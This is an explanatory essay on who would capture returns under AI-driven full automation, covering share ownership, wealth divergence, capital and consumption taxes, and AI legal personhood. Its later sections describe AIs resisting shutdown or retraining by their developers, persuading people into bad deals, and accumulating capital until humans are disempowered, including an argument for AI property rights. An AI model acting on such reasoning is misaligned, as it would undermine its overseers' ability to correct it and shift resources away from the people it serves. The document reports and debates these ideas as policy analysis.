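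### Who owns American wealth

Most households would receive very little of the return. Eldar and Van Loo report that the bottom 90 per cent of American households owned around 22 per cent of public companies in 2000 and 11 per cent about two decades later. More Americans than ever owned shares by then, but many households had acquired only small holdings, mostly in retirement accounts, and the richest tenth's share of the total had grown.

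Economists summarise such distributions with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one holder has everything. Trammell and Patel give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Measures of wealth inequality are uncertain. Their essay originally gave 0.83 for wealth, from a report by the bank UBS that has since gone offline, and Trammell replaced it because the report may have been wrong. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

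If every kind of capital became equally productive and all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But different people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own home.

Owning a house gives someone little claim on the returns from AI. Houses aren't used to make chips, train models or generate power, and Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich of the future will compete for ordinary family homes around Kansas City. Most of a house's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people. A paid-off house spares its owner the rent, which matters a great deal to someone without a wage, but that saving doesn't grow with AI companies' profits.

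Shares are a much better claim, but 42 per cent of Americans own none and many others own very few. Trammell and Patel found no direct estimate of the Gini coefficient for public shares, so they calculated one from the 2023 distribution of American households' holdings. The last column below applies the same distribution to Anthropic, valued at $1.3 trillion, as if 130 million American households together owned the entire company.

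| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of public stock | Equivalent in Anthropic, per household |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | $540,000 |
| Next 9% | 39% | $43,000 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $1,500 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | $200 |

To get the coefficient, add up the holdings from the bottom. The poorest 50 per cent of households own 1 per cent of the shares, the poorest 90 per cent own 7 per cent and the poorest 99 per cent own 46 per cent. On a graph of these running totals, with households along one side and shares along the other, the area under the line is 0.05 if holdings are equal within each group. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area:

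1 − (2 × 0.05) = 0.9.

Holdings within the top 1 per cent are surely very unequal, so the true figure is probably well over 0.9.

In the table, the bottom 90 per cent own 7 per cent of shares, less than the 11 per cent that Eldar and Van Loo report. Their data are older, and they describe the group as households with incomes under $180,000. A retired couple with a low income and a large portfolio could be in the bottom 90 per cent by income but the top tenth by wealth.

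Ownership is somewhat broader than these figures suggest, because the Federal Reserve data that Eldar and Van Loo use count pension entitlements separately from shares and mutual funds. In a 401(k), the usual American workplace account, the saver gets the full benefit if AI shares rise. A traditional pension promises a fixed income, so most of the gain would go to the employer that has to fund it. People whose jobs never came with a pension get none of these gains.

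### Companies that savers could not buy

All these share figures cover only publicly traded companies. Excluding financial companies, private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 per cent by the time Trammell and Patel wrote their essay. Usually only founders, early employees and large investors can buy into private firms, which is one reason the rich can earn higher returns.

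Trammell and Patel link the growth of private ownership to the kind of assets firms now have. Outsiders can value a fleet of lorries fairly easily, but an unfinished AI model is much harder to value, and publishing the details would help competitors. Large investors can study a firm privately before investing, but small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares and the firm has less reason to go public. If secret technology comes to make up more of companies' value, ownership could become even more private.

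*Who Owns the Machines* gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which a Gulf ruler could invest in but an American with a 401(k) could not. That changed in June 2026, when Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, raised $75 billion in a stock-market listing (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic followed in November, and OpenAI expects to list in 2027. AI infrastructure has become so expensive to build that even companies with secrets to protect seek money from public investors.

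Some savers became part-owners of SpaceX through index funds, without choosing to. An index fund holds every company on a published list, usually in proportion to the value of each company's shares that are available to trade. *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that funds tracking MSCI's indexes, which together hold $5.79 trillion, had to buy SpaceX within ten trading days. The research firm Morningstar valued the company at $780 billion, less than half the asking price. If Morningstar was right, those savers overpaid the existing owners for their stake in AI.

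They also got almost no say, because Musk holds 84 per cent of SpaceX's votes, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. He might still have about 74 per cent if a merger with Tesla, which directors were negotiating in late November, goes ahead.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's listing was the largest ever. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised about $93.5 billion. Existing holders sold only 2 per cent of these shares and the company issued the rest, so the earlier owners kept nearly all their shares.

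Press reports gave different values for Anthropic as a whole. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*, gave $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave $1.3 trillion for the next day, although the share price had risen to $97. The first valuation implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

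On either count, the public offering was between 6 and 8 per cent of the company. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for individual investors. That is at most about 1.7 per cent of Anthropic, and only people with savings to invest could apply. Index funds and 401(k) accounts should acquire more of the company over time, according to *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026).

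Amazon and Google have much larger holdings. Anthropic's filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7 per cent after the listing and Google 13.7 per cent, EconoTimes reported. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic's computing suppliers therefore stand to gain if profits move from their own layer to Anthropic's.

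Anyone with an ordinary index fund already had an indirect stake in Anthropic through Amazon and Google, which have been publicly traded for decades. Together, the two companies own more than three times as much of Anthropic as was sold in the public offering. Most of the largest data-centre owners, including Microsoft and Meta, are also listed, so a fund holder has a small piece of nearly every layer. The main obstacle for the poorer half of Americans is that they have very little money in funds.

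Those who bought at the listing also bought late. Private investors had put $65 billion into Anthropic in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so most of the gain from the company's growth to a trillion dollars had already gone to its founders, employees and private backers, and to shareholders of the listed companies that had invested early. The new shareholders will do well only if the company's value rises well above that.

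The right to Anthropic's profits is also separate from control of the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. Members of the public get one vote per share, while Amazon, Google and other business partners mainly hold shares that normally have no votes.

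OpenAI remains private. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company and appoints its board, while Microsoft owns 27 per cent. Those stakes may have shrunk if OpenAI has issued new shares since. When the company filed confidentially for a listing in June, it said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

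OpenAI has since moved its expected IPO to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said days earlier that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Investors may want shares in AI companies but doubt that OpenAI will keep enough of its revenue.

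## How holdings diverge when capital earns most of the income

Economists who discuss full automation usually assume that the returns on capital will go to its existing owners in proportion to what they hold. Someone with a thousandth of the world's capital would receive a thousandth of the income from it. Unequal holdings would then produce unequal incomes, but the inequality would not necessarily grow.

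According to Trammell and Patel, wealth inequality would stay the same if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. All fortunes would then grow at the same speed, so the ratios between them would not change. The Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. That is higher than today's 0.75 for American wealth, partly because poorer households hold so much of their wealth in houses.

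Families are unlikely to save at the same rate or earn the same returns. The rich have historically saved a larger share of their income than the poor, and larger fortunes have earned higher returns. Even modest differences in saving or returns lead to very large gaps in wealth over time. Suppose one family has 100 units of capital that grow at 12 per cent a year, and another has 1 unit that grows at 8 per cent.

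| Years | Larger family | Smaller family | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 25 | 1,700 | 6.8 | 248 to 1 |
| 50 | 28,900 | 46.9 | 616 to 1 |
| 100 | 8,350,000 | 2,200 | 3,797 to 1 |

After 50 years, the family with smaller holdings has nearly 47 times what it started with, but it has fallen much further behind the other family. If both families' holdings had grown at the same rate, the ratio between them would still be 100 to 1.

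Differences in spending can separate the families as much as differences in returns. If both earn 12 per cent but the one with less capital spends a third of its income, its capital grows at 8 per cent. Without wages, these differences would be hard to avoid. At a 12 per cent return, a household with $100,000 receives $12,000 a year and would probably have to spend all of it. A household with $1 billion receives $120 million a year and could spend $20 million of it while its fortune still grew by 10 per cent.

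### Piketty's thesis and its critics

Thomas Piketty made a general version of this argument famous in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). If the return on capital, *r*, exceeds the economy's growth rate, *g*, the fortunes of people who reinvest enough of their returns grow faster than other people's incomes. With *r* at 5 per cent and *g* at 1 per cent, a family could spend four fifths of its return and still keep pace with the economy. Piketty estimates that *r* has been about 4 to 5 per cent since antiquity, according to the New York Fed (2015). Some of the evidence comes from land, which sold for 20 to 25 times its yearly rent both in ancient Rome and in Jane Austen's Britain.

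In *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, Piketty (2016) calls the gap between *r* and *g* an important reason why wealth was so concentrated before the First World War, but not "the only or even the primary tool" for forecasting this century. Institutions and political shocks also matter.

Most critics object that accumulation should correct itself, because capital has not easily replaced labour in the past. Piketty's evidence that capital has easily replaced labour comes from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was unusually scarce relative to output. If labour could not easily replace capital, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel respond that governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who allowed for depreciation and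 changing prices, left out housing, and found that the amount of capital and its share of income had moved in opposite directions.

They also argue from the history of growth. If capital had been able to expand production without more labour, each improvement in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. They conclude that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines no longer need workers.

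Two fortunes diverge whenever one grows faster than the other, so the table's arithmetic applies even without full automation. But full automation would remove the falling returns that used to slow the growth of large fortunes, and it would make capital the source of nearly all income. As long as most people live on wages, a widening wealth gap has much less effect on what they can buy. In Albrecht's Scenario B, an intermediate case, total capital eventually stops growing, but families with higher returns could still increase their share at other people's expense.

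People who own little can also lose out long before machines do everything. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which automation raises output, total consumption and total wages. Households with low skills and little wealth still consume less than they would have without automation, because their wages are exposed to it and they have few assets to make up the difference. This result depends on the figures chosen for the model, so it shows only that these households can lose while the totals rise.

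### Why large fortunes could keep growing faster

Piketty found that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. Large funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes persistent differences in returns, like those economists have measured, in a model economy. Those differences are enough to concentrate wealth heavily at the top.

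Some of the best investments are young companies that grow quickly by taking customers from established ones. They are usually private at that stage, so small savers miss most of the gains. These gains concentrate wealth within a generation, but they also let founders who started with little overtake the heirs of old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this mobility to end when AI systems do the founders' work, because the investors who own the systems would collect the founders' share too.

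AI might also narrow the gap in returns by giving everyone an excellent financial adviser. But if better advice costs more, the rich will still buy more of it. Suppose research costing $1 million a year adds two percentage points to an investor's return. The fee is 0.1 per cent of a $1 billion fortune, but far more than someone with $100,000 could pay. Ten thousand people with $100,000 each could, though, pool their savings and buy the same research for the same 0.1 per cent.

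Pooling would therefore remove much of the disadvantage if the fund could buy the same assets as a billionaire. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely and making it easier for fast-growing firms to go public, or harder for them to stay private. They think financial technology could narrow the gap in returns but doubt it would close it. The stock-market listings of SpaceX and Anthropic give some reason for optimism about access, although small investors bought in late. Even perfect access would not help the household that has to live on its $12,000, which would still have nothing left to reinvest.

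Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the most. Suppose a player wins a bet 60 per cent of the time. A win pays a profit equal to the stake, and a loss costs the whole stake. After 100 rounds, someone who stakes 5 per cent of their current wealth each time will typically have 2.4 times as much as they started with, and someone who stakes 20 per cent will typically have about 7.5 times as much. At 50 per cent, the typical player loses 97 per cent of their starting wealth, and anyone who stakes everything loses it all the first time the bet fails.

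The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, here 20 per cent. Trammell and Patel explain that if everyone saved equally and had the same opportunities, people who roughly followed this rule would almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. A household that needs its capital to buy food can't afford a long run of losses, so it will probably invest more cautiously and fall behind. Trammell and Patel suggest that people who want to catch up from far behind should take unusually large risks, although most of them would go bust.

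### Heirs, newcomers and poor countries

Wars and extravagant heirs have broken up large fortunes. Under full automation, a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to protect themselves with trusts that pay their descendants an income but stop them from spending the capital quickly. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, which would hardly slow the growth of a foundation with annual returns several times that high.

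In *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay, Zvi doubts that inheritance would matter, because a world with such advanced AI would probably have cured ageing. The original owners would then keep their fortunes rather than leave them to heirs who might squander them.

Without wages, people would lose the usual way of acquiring capital. Today someone who starts with nothing, saves $10,000 a year from their pay and earns a 5 per cent annual return will have about $1.2 million after 40 years. Under full automation, parents could still pass on knowledge and good habits, but these would no longer help a child earn a living. A child's wealth would depend on how much the parents owned, how many children they had and how much they gave away.

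Similarly, over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because their workers became much more productive once they had modern equipment and methods. If robots can do the work, a large workforce is no longer a reason to build a factory in a poor country. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they began with. A country with $20,000 of capital per person would then remain a tenth as rich as one with $200,000, as long as both reinvested at the same rate.

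Some countries could become poorer in absolute terms. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) models a country that exports labour-intensive goods, such as clothes, and imports the rest. When machines replace labour elsewhere, the price of its exports falls, so it can afford fewer imports even though the world produces more.

In Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest model, the damage is temporary. More productive capital attracts more investment, which eventually raises wages above their old level. That recovery may not happen if land or natural resources are also scarce, because their owners can end up with the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz think that countries such as China, which have moved beyond cheap labour, may be among the winners. A redistributive tax in the United States could compensate Americans but would do little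 for workers in the other countries, such as garment workers in Bangladesh, because there is no global system for compensating them.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, at rates that rise with wealth, to stop fortunes from diverging. In the example of the two families, a government would have to take about 3.6 per cent of the larger family's capital every year to hold the ratio at 100 to 1. Taxing both families at the same rate would slow the growth of their fortunes equally, so the ratio would keep growing as before unless the government gave the smaller family some of the money.

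California's Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, was much milder than that. It would have taken 5 per cent of fortunes above $1 billion, once. A fortune growing at 12 per cent a year recovers that loss in less than six months. Voters rejected the proposal by 52 per cent to 48, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). They also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets. Opponents had warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income-tax payments.

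Opponents of California's wealth tax also had far more money than its supporters. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*. Such spending may make a tax on great wealth harder to pass as wealth concentrates, although the vote was close enough that supporters plan to try again in 2028. Taxes on high incomes did better. Voters in Washington State kept a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, ABC News reports, and Colorado adopted higher rates for higher incomes.

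The danger of capital flight would grow with automation. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with the lower tax. At a return of 5 per cent, the investor will have twice as much capital there as in the other country after about eight years. At a return of 100 per cent, this takes about seven months. Fast depreciation also makes leaving easier, since a data centre's owner can let its chips become obsolete and install the replacements abroad. Robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers, so they might operate in international waters or in space.

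Large countries can now pressure tax havens. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. That worked because Switzerland needed the American economy more than America needed Switzerland. But if growth depends on capital alone, a haven that attracts enough could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Zvi thinks that a wealth tax in California today would drive the technology industry out, but that the major powers could enforce one worldwide if they wanted to.

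Saez and Zucman, in *Final Response*, list Germany, France and Sweden among the European countries that used to tax wealth, and Norway, Spain and Switzerland among those that still do. They favour wealth taxes and don't think the European record proves that such taxes must fail. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes wealth taxes, cites a study of 20 rich countries between 1980 and 1999 in which the taxes slowed growth only modestly. It also cites a simulation in which annual rates of 1 to 2 per cent on the wealthy eventually shrank the American capital stock by 13 per cent. Trammell and Patel concede that wealth taxes would harm growth more under full automation, when growth would depend on how much people saved.

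In Economic Forces, Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying for a capital tax as long as their labour still mattered. Even if every country imposed it, people could avoid it by saving less. Suppose savers insist on a return of 3 per cent after depreciation and tax. If governments take a quarter of the return, investments have to earn 4 per cent before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, so each worker has less equipment and earns less. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the capital stock shrinks.

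Workers lose less from the tax when machines lose value faster. If owners can deduct depreciation, equipment that loses 5 per cent of its value a year has to earn 8 per cent without the tax and 9 per cent with it. In an economy where capital receives a constant 70 per cent of income, that increase would eventually lower wages by about 24 per cent. AI chips that lose 30 per cent a year have to earn 33 per cent without the tax and 34 per cent with it. This is a much smaller proportional increase, and wages would fall by about 7 per cent. The rapid obsolescence that Albrecht cites against unlimited accumulation therefore weakens the case against the tax, but doesn't remove it, because in both examples workers would lose slightly more in wages than the tax raised.

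These are long-run effects. Owners can't undo investments they have already made, so at first they would bear most of the tax. And when wages have almost disappeared, people have little to lose if wages fall further and a lot to gain from the revenue. Zvi similarly argues that in an economy as rich as the one Trammell and Patel describe, a very small tax could support everyone without capital.

A tax on large inheritances might discourage saving less than an annual tax would. Many people care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, and Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel would use some of the revenue to add to small inheritances, perhaps with a grant to every baby. This would spread ownership as well as income, but the tax would raise little if rich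 people lived indefinitely.

### Taxing what people spend

Many economists would rather tax consumption. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue as wages shrink, because they don't penalise saving. Under a 25 per cent sales tax, $125 buys $100 worth of goods. Someone who invests the $125 for a year at 12 per cent has $140, which buys $112 worth, so the saver still earns 12 per cent. A 25 per cent tax on the return would have cut it to 9 per cent.

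The tax also reaches wealth that people already have. Shaviro (2016) gives the example of Adam and Barbara, who each consume $100,000 this year and pay the same tax, although Adam also has $100 million in savings. Adam owes nothing on the savings until he spends them, but the eventual tax grows with his investments, so he gains nothing by putting it off.

A consumption tax combined with equal payments to everyone could redistribute a great deal. Suppose an economy has two people, one with $1 million a year to spend and the other with $10,000. The government charges a 100 per cent sales tax and gives each of them half the revenue. When both have spent all their money, including the payments, the first has consumed goods worth $752,500 and the second $257,500. The ratio has dropped from 100:1 to about 3:1.

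In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, the government can bring consumption as close to equality as it likes by raising the consumption tax. Real governments would face evasion and untaxed production at home long before consumption was nearly equal. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a tax on capital should then play a supporting part. They estimate that replacing all current American taxes with a flat consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent.

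However, the first person in the example still owns about 99 per cent of the capital. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a flat consumption tax is more efficient, but capital would eventually become completely concentrated under it. They want to tax capital so that power as well as income is widely shared. If only income mattered, they say, the state might as well own everything and divide the proceeds equally.

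A consumption tax can be progressive. *If you are actually concerned about inequality* suggests that most people could pay an ordinary income tax with an unlimited deduction for savings, and pay tax on the money when they withdraw it. The rates could then rise with spending. But the rich could delay spending until a government lowered the rates. The tax would also miss some spending that brings influence, because it counts as investment, as when a billionaire buys a newspaper to sway elections. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026) likewise argues that consumption taxes are unlikely to be a satisfactory response to inequality, whatever their other merits.

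Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that most countries already tax dividends, interest and capital gains, despite the standard theory that they shouldn't. He thinks they do so partly because people are more willing to see an economic system as legitimate if the owners of capital pay tax, and that this would matter even more if AI made those owners enormously rich.

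Korinek and Lockwood also foresee a later stage when taxing human consumption would no longer raise enough, because AI systems would use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems' capital directly, at about 4 per cent a year in their simplest model, a common estimate of the yearly rate at which people discount the future. Weinzierl doubts this would work if humans were no longer in charge, since it is unclear why the AI systems would let anyone tax them.

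## Whether returns stay with human owners or pass to the machines

Economists who model full automation usually treat AI systems as property, so whatever a machine earns belongs to its owner, however clever the machine is. In the same way, a racehorse's owner collects the prize money even though the horse runs far faster than the owner can.

Zvi expects wealth to follow intelligence instead. In a world of very capable AI, the AIs given the job of seeking returns would earn the best ones, so if the law let AIs own capital, they would end up with all of it. The comparison with a horse fails because an AI that could do every kind of valuable work could also, unlike a horse, bargain over its share of the returns, choose investments and buy the business it worked for.

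Current law supports the economists. As the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, AI systems are property, so the companies that own them will own their labour and everything it produces, and can delete any system that refuses to work. Salib and Goldstein want to change that law.

The economists' answer holds however intelligent machines become, but only if AIs can't own property, someone enforces people's property rights, and people reinvest well enough to keep up. Zvi lists all three among Trammell and Patel's unstated premises, and adds that people would be choosing their investments when machines can outthink them.

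### How the human share could leak away

The blog essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that people will lose their share even if they start out owning everything, based on how landed aristocracies lost their dominance during industrialisation. New kinds of capital might include ownership of digital minds, which nobody can buy in advance.

An investor cannot easily solve this by buying a share of every company. Index funds mostly hold large, established companies, and in a period of rapid change much of the growth comes from firms too new to be in the index. No fund holds every start-up, even in Silicon Valley. Venture capital funds come closer, but most savers can invest in them only through a pension fund and a chain of middlemen who each take a fee. Some of the best new firms need so little money that they sell hardly any shares to outsiders.

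Even investors who finance a new venture can't collect everything it earns, because they don't know in advance what it will be worth. Suppose people own all the chips, and three AI-run ventures want to rent the same amount of computing. It is worth $60 a day to one venture, $80 to another and $100 to the third, but the chips' owner can't tell them apart and has to charge a single price. The owner earns most by charging $60, which brings in $180 a day. The computing is worth $240 a day to the ventures in total, so they keep $60, or 25 per cent. If several chip owners competed, the ventures would keep more.

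If people own the ventures, that $60 goes to other people. Leakage is the fraction of newly created capital that ends up owned by AI systems instead of people, so the $60 counts as leakage only if the AIs can keep it.

Leakage compounds. Suppose all capital grows by a fraction *g* each year. A fraction *l* of the growth on human-owned capital leaks to AIs, which also keep all the growth on whatever they already own. If people start with everything, then after *t* years

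human share = [(1 + *g*(1 − *l*)) / (1 + *g*)]^*t*.

With growth of 30 per cent and leakage of 10 per cent, 100 units of capital become 130 in the first year, and people own 127 of them. Their share falls to 97.7 per cent and keeps shrinking by the same proportion every year.

| Leakage | Years for the human share to halve, at 3% growth | Years for the human share to halve, at 30% growth | Human share once capital has grown a millionfold, at 30% growth |
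|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,400 | 300 | 89% |
| 10% | 240 | 30 | 29% |
| 50% | 47 | 5.7 | 0.2% |

The essay holds that people can't keep control of a growing economy unless they capture 100 per cent of the new value. In the formula, any leakage to the machines eventually reduces the human share to nothing, but at 1 per cent this takes so long that it hardly matters. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year, the human share would take about 300 years to halve. The economy would by then be about 10^34 times as large, so growth would surely stop first. Leakage of 10 per cent is more serious, though people would own about 1,200 times as much as they started with by the time their share had halved. At 50 per cent, their holdings would little more than double by that point.

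The essay's guess that established owners now capture less than half of the value created by economic growth is a poor estimate of *l*, because the rest currently goes to other people, such as founders, employees and customers. AI companies have also needed enormous amounts of outside money, as the recent stock-market listings show, unlike cheap start-ups that can grow without investors.

The share of returns that would go to machines depends partly on whether people can make AIs reliably serve their owners. A commenter on the essay argued that if people can do this, they would probably keep most of the capital. It would be like an industrial revolution in which the new industrialists and their workers were all devoted to enriching the old aristocrats. Another commenter was less hopeful, because people sometimes accept bad deals and a persuasive AI could get more out of them than one would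 expect from their legal position.

Even AIs that worked for themselves might save little from their wages. If an AI earned $100 a day and an identical copy cost $10 a day to run, making more copies would be profitable until competition pushed the wage down towards $10. The AIs would then have almost nothing to invest, and most of the gain would go to their customers and to whoever owned the computers. Legal limits on copying could keep wages higher. AIs would probably accumulate more by running businesses and investing than by doing jobs.

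People could also fall behind AIs by spending part of their returns. Suppose AIs already own some capital and both groups earn 30 per cent a year. If people spend five percentage points of that return and AIs reinvest everything, human holdings grow by 25 per cent a year and AI holdings by 30 per cent. The ratio of human to AI wealth then halves about every 18 years. If people began with 99 per cent of all capital, AIs would own half of it after about 117 years.

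Those five points would soon be a very large sum, though. After 18 years, people would own and consume more than 50 times as much as at the start. If they settled for consuming ten times as much, they would fall behind the AIs more slowly. AIs with their own goals might also use up resources pursuing them. But Zvi points out that what AIs do with their wealth may not count as consumption in the usual sense, so a consumption tax would fall mostly on people and widen the gap.

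### Whether an AI can own anything in 2026

In the United States, AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't have rights and duties of their own (AI Frontiers, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, 2026). Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to keep it that way, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. Some newer bills explicitly bar AI from owning property or holding corporate office. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), and a Kentucky representative proposed another in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

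AI systems had no such rights before these laws, which mainly stop judges from granting them. AI Frontiers notes that the bans don't address whether an AI can run a company, which is a legal person that can own almost anything.

John Nay, founder of Norm Ai, and his co-authors argued in *Science* in 2023 that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. The AI wouldn't own the company's money, but it could decide how to spend it.

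*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), co-written by Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, sets out a plan to allow this openly. An AI agent would manage the daily affairs of an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which could buy and sell property, take on debts and go to court at the agent's direction. Each AIC would have a single member, a person or another company, who would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would not be liable for its debts except in cases such as fraud or underfunding. A committee would decide which AICs to admit, and the trial would end after 30 months. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would also require the member to be able to terminate the AI agent.

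Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that one of the plan's two authors would run the scheme and the other heads the firm building it. Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, says the bill will probably not reach the legislature until 2027 and asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a type of company for businesses that AI runs, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill calls these "non-human corporations", but each would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. The bill had not become law by late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan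 de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings that it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

Neither plan would make an AI a full owner. Alchian separates three rights of ownership. Delaware's AI agent would have day-to-day power over two of them, using the company's property and selling it, but the company, and through it the member, would keep the third, the right to the wealth. Such companies would therefore cause no leakage as long as their members could collect the profits and replace the agent.

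The economist Claudio Zucca has a different worry about legal personhood for AI, which Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises. Creating another AI entity costs almost nothing, so owners could divide a business among many of them, each with too little money to pay for the harm it causes. The owners would then gain at other people's expense, and the machines would gain nothing.

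In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call AI personhood unjustified and disastrous and recommend that humans stay in control. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect prohibition to fail because AI-run businesses would move offshore or onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court. If they are right, one permissive country might be enough for AIs to start accumulating property, regardless of Idaho's law.

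### The case for letting AIs own property

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies already can, would help protect people. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI, if capable, has good reason to resist. Each side then does best by disabling the other, even though a fight would do both great harm.

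This is a prisoner's dilemma, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose each side gets 5 if both keep the peace and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Attacking pays better whatever the other side does. Now suppose that trading peacefully for years would be worth another 10 to each side. Peace is then worth 15 to each, so neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. (A side that expected an attack would still do better to fight.)

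A treaty in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. Courts can enforce smaller, ordinary contracts, such as one in which people might supply computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. AIs would need property rights to keep what they earned, and once they had something to lose, courts could also fine them for fraud or violence.

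This depends on people having something that AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human labour useful for longer than many people think. But if people's work ends up contributing only about 1 per cent of output, as in Restrepo's model, trade in human labour would give AIs only a weak reason to keep the peace.

In Windfall Trust, Salib and Goldstein make a separate argument that letting AIs keep some of their earnings would increase growth, because the AIs would work harder, invent more and move to the jobs where they were most useful. They compare AIs without rights to serfs and cite research finding that the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18 per cent. Serfs had little reason to work hard when a landlord took what they produced, and the comparison assumes that the same is true of AIs. But an AI would hold back only if it had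 goals that its work did not serve, and developers are trying to build AIs without such goals.

Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs might end up consuming half of all resources, but reply that faster growth would eventually more than double the economy, leaving people better off. The leakage formula, under which human wealth grows at *g*(1 − *l*) a year, shows when this holds. Suppose the economy would grow at 25 per cent a year without AI rights and at 30 per cent with them. At 10 per cent leakage, human wealth would grow at 27 per cent, so people would be richer with AI rights even as their share of the total fell towards zero. At 50 per cent leakage, it would grow at only 15 per cent, and people would be better off keeping the AIs as property.

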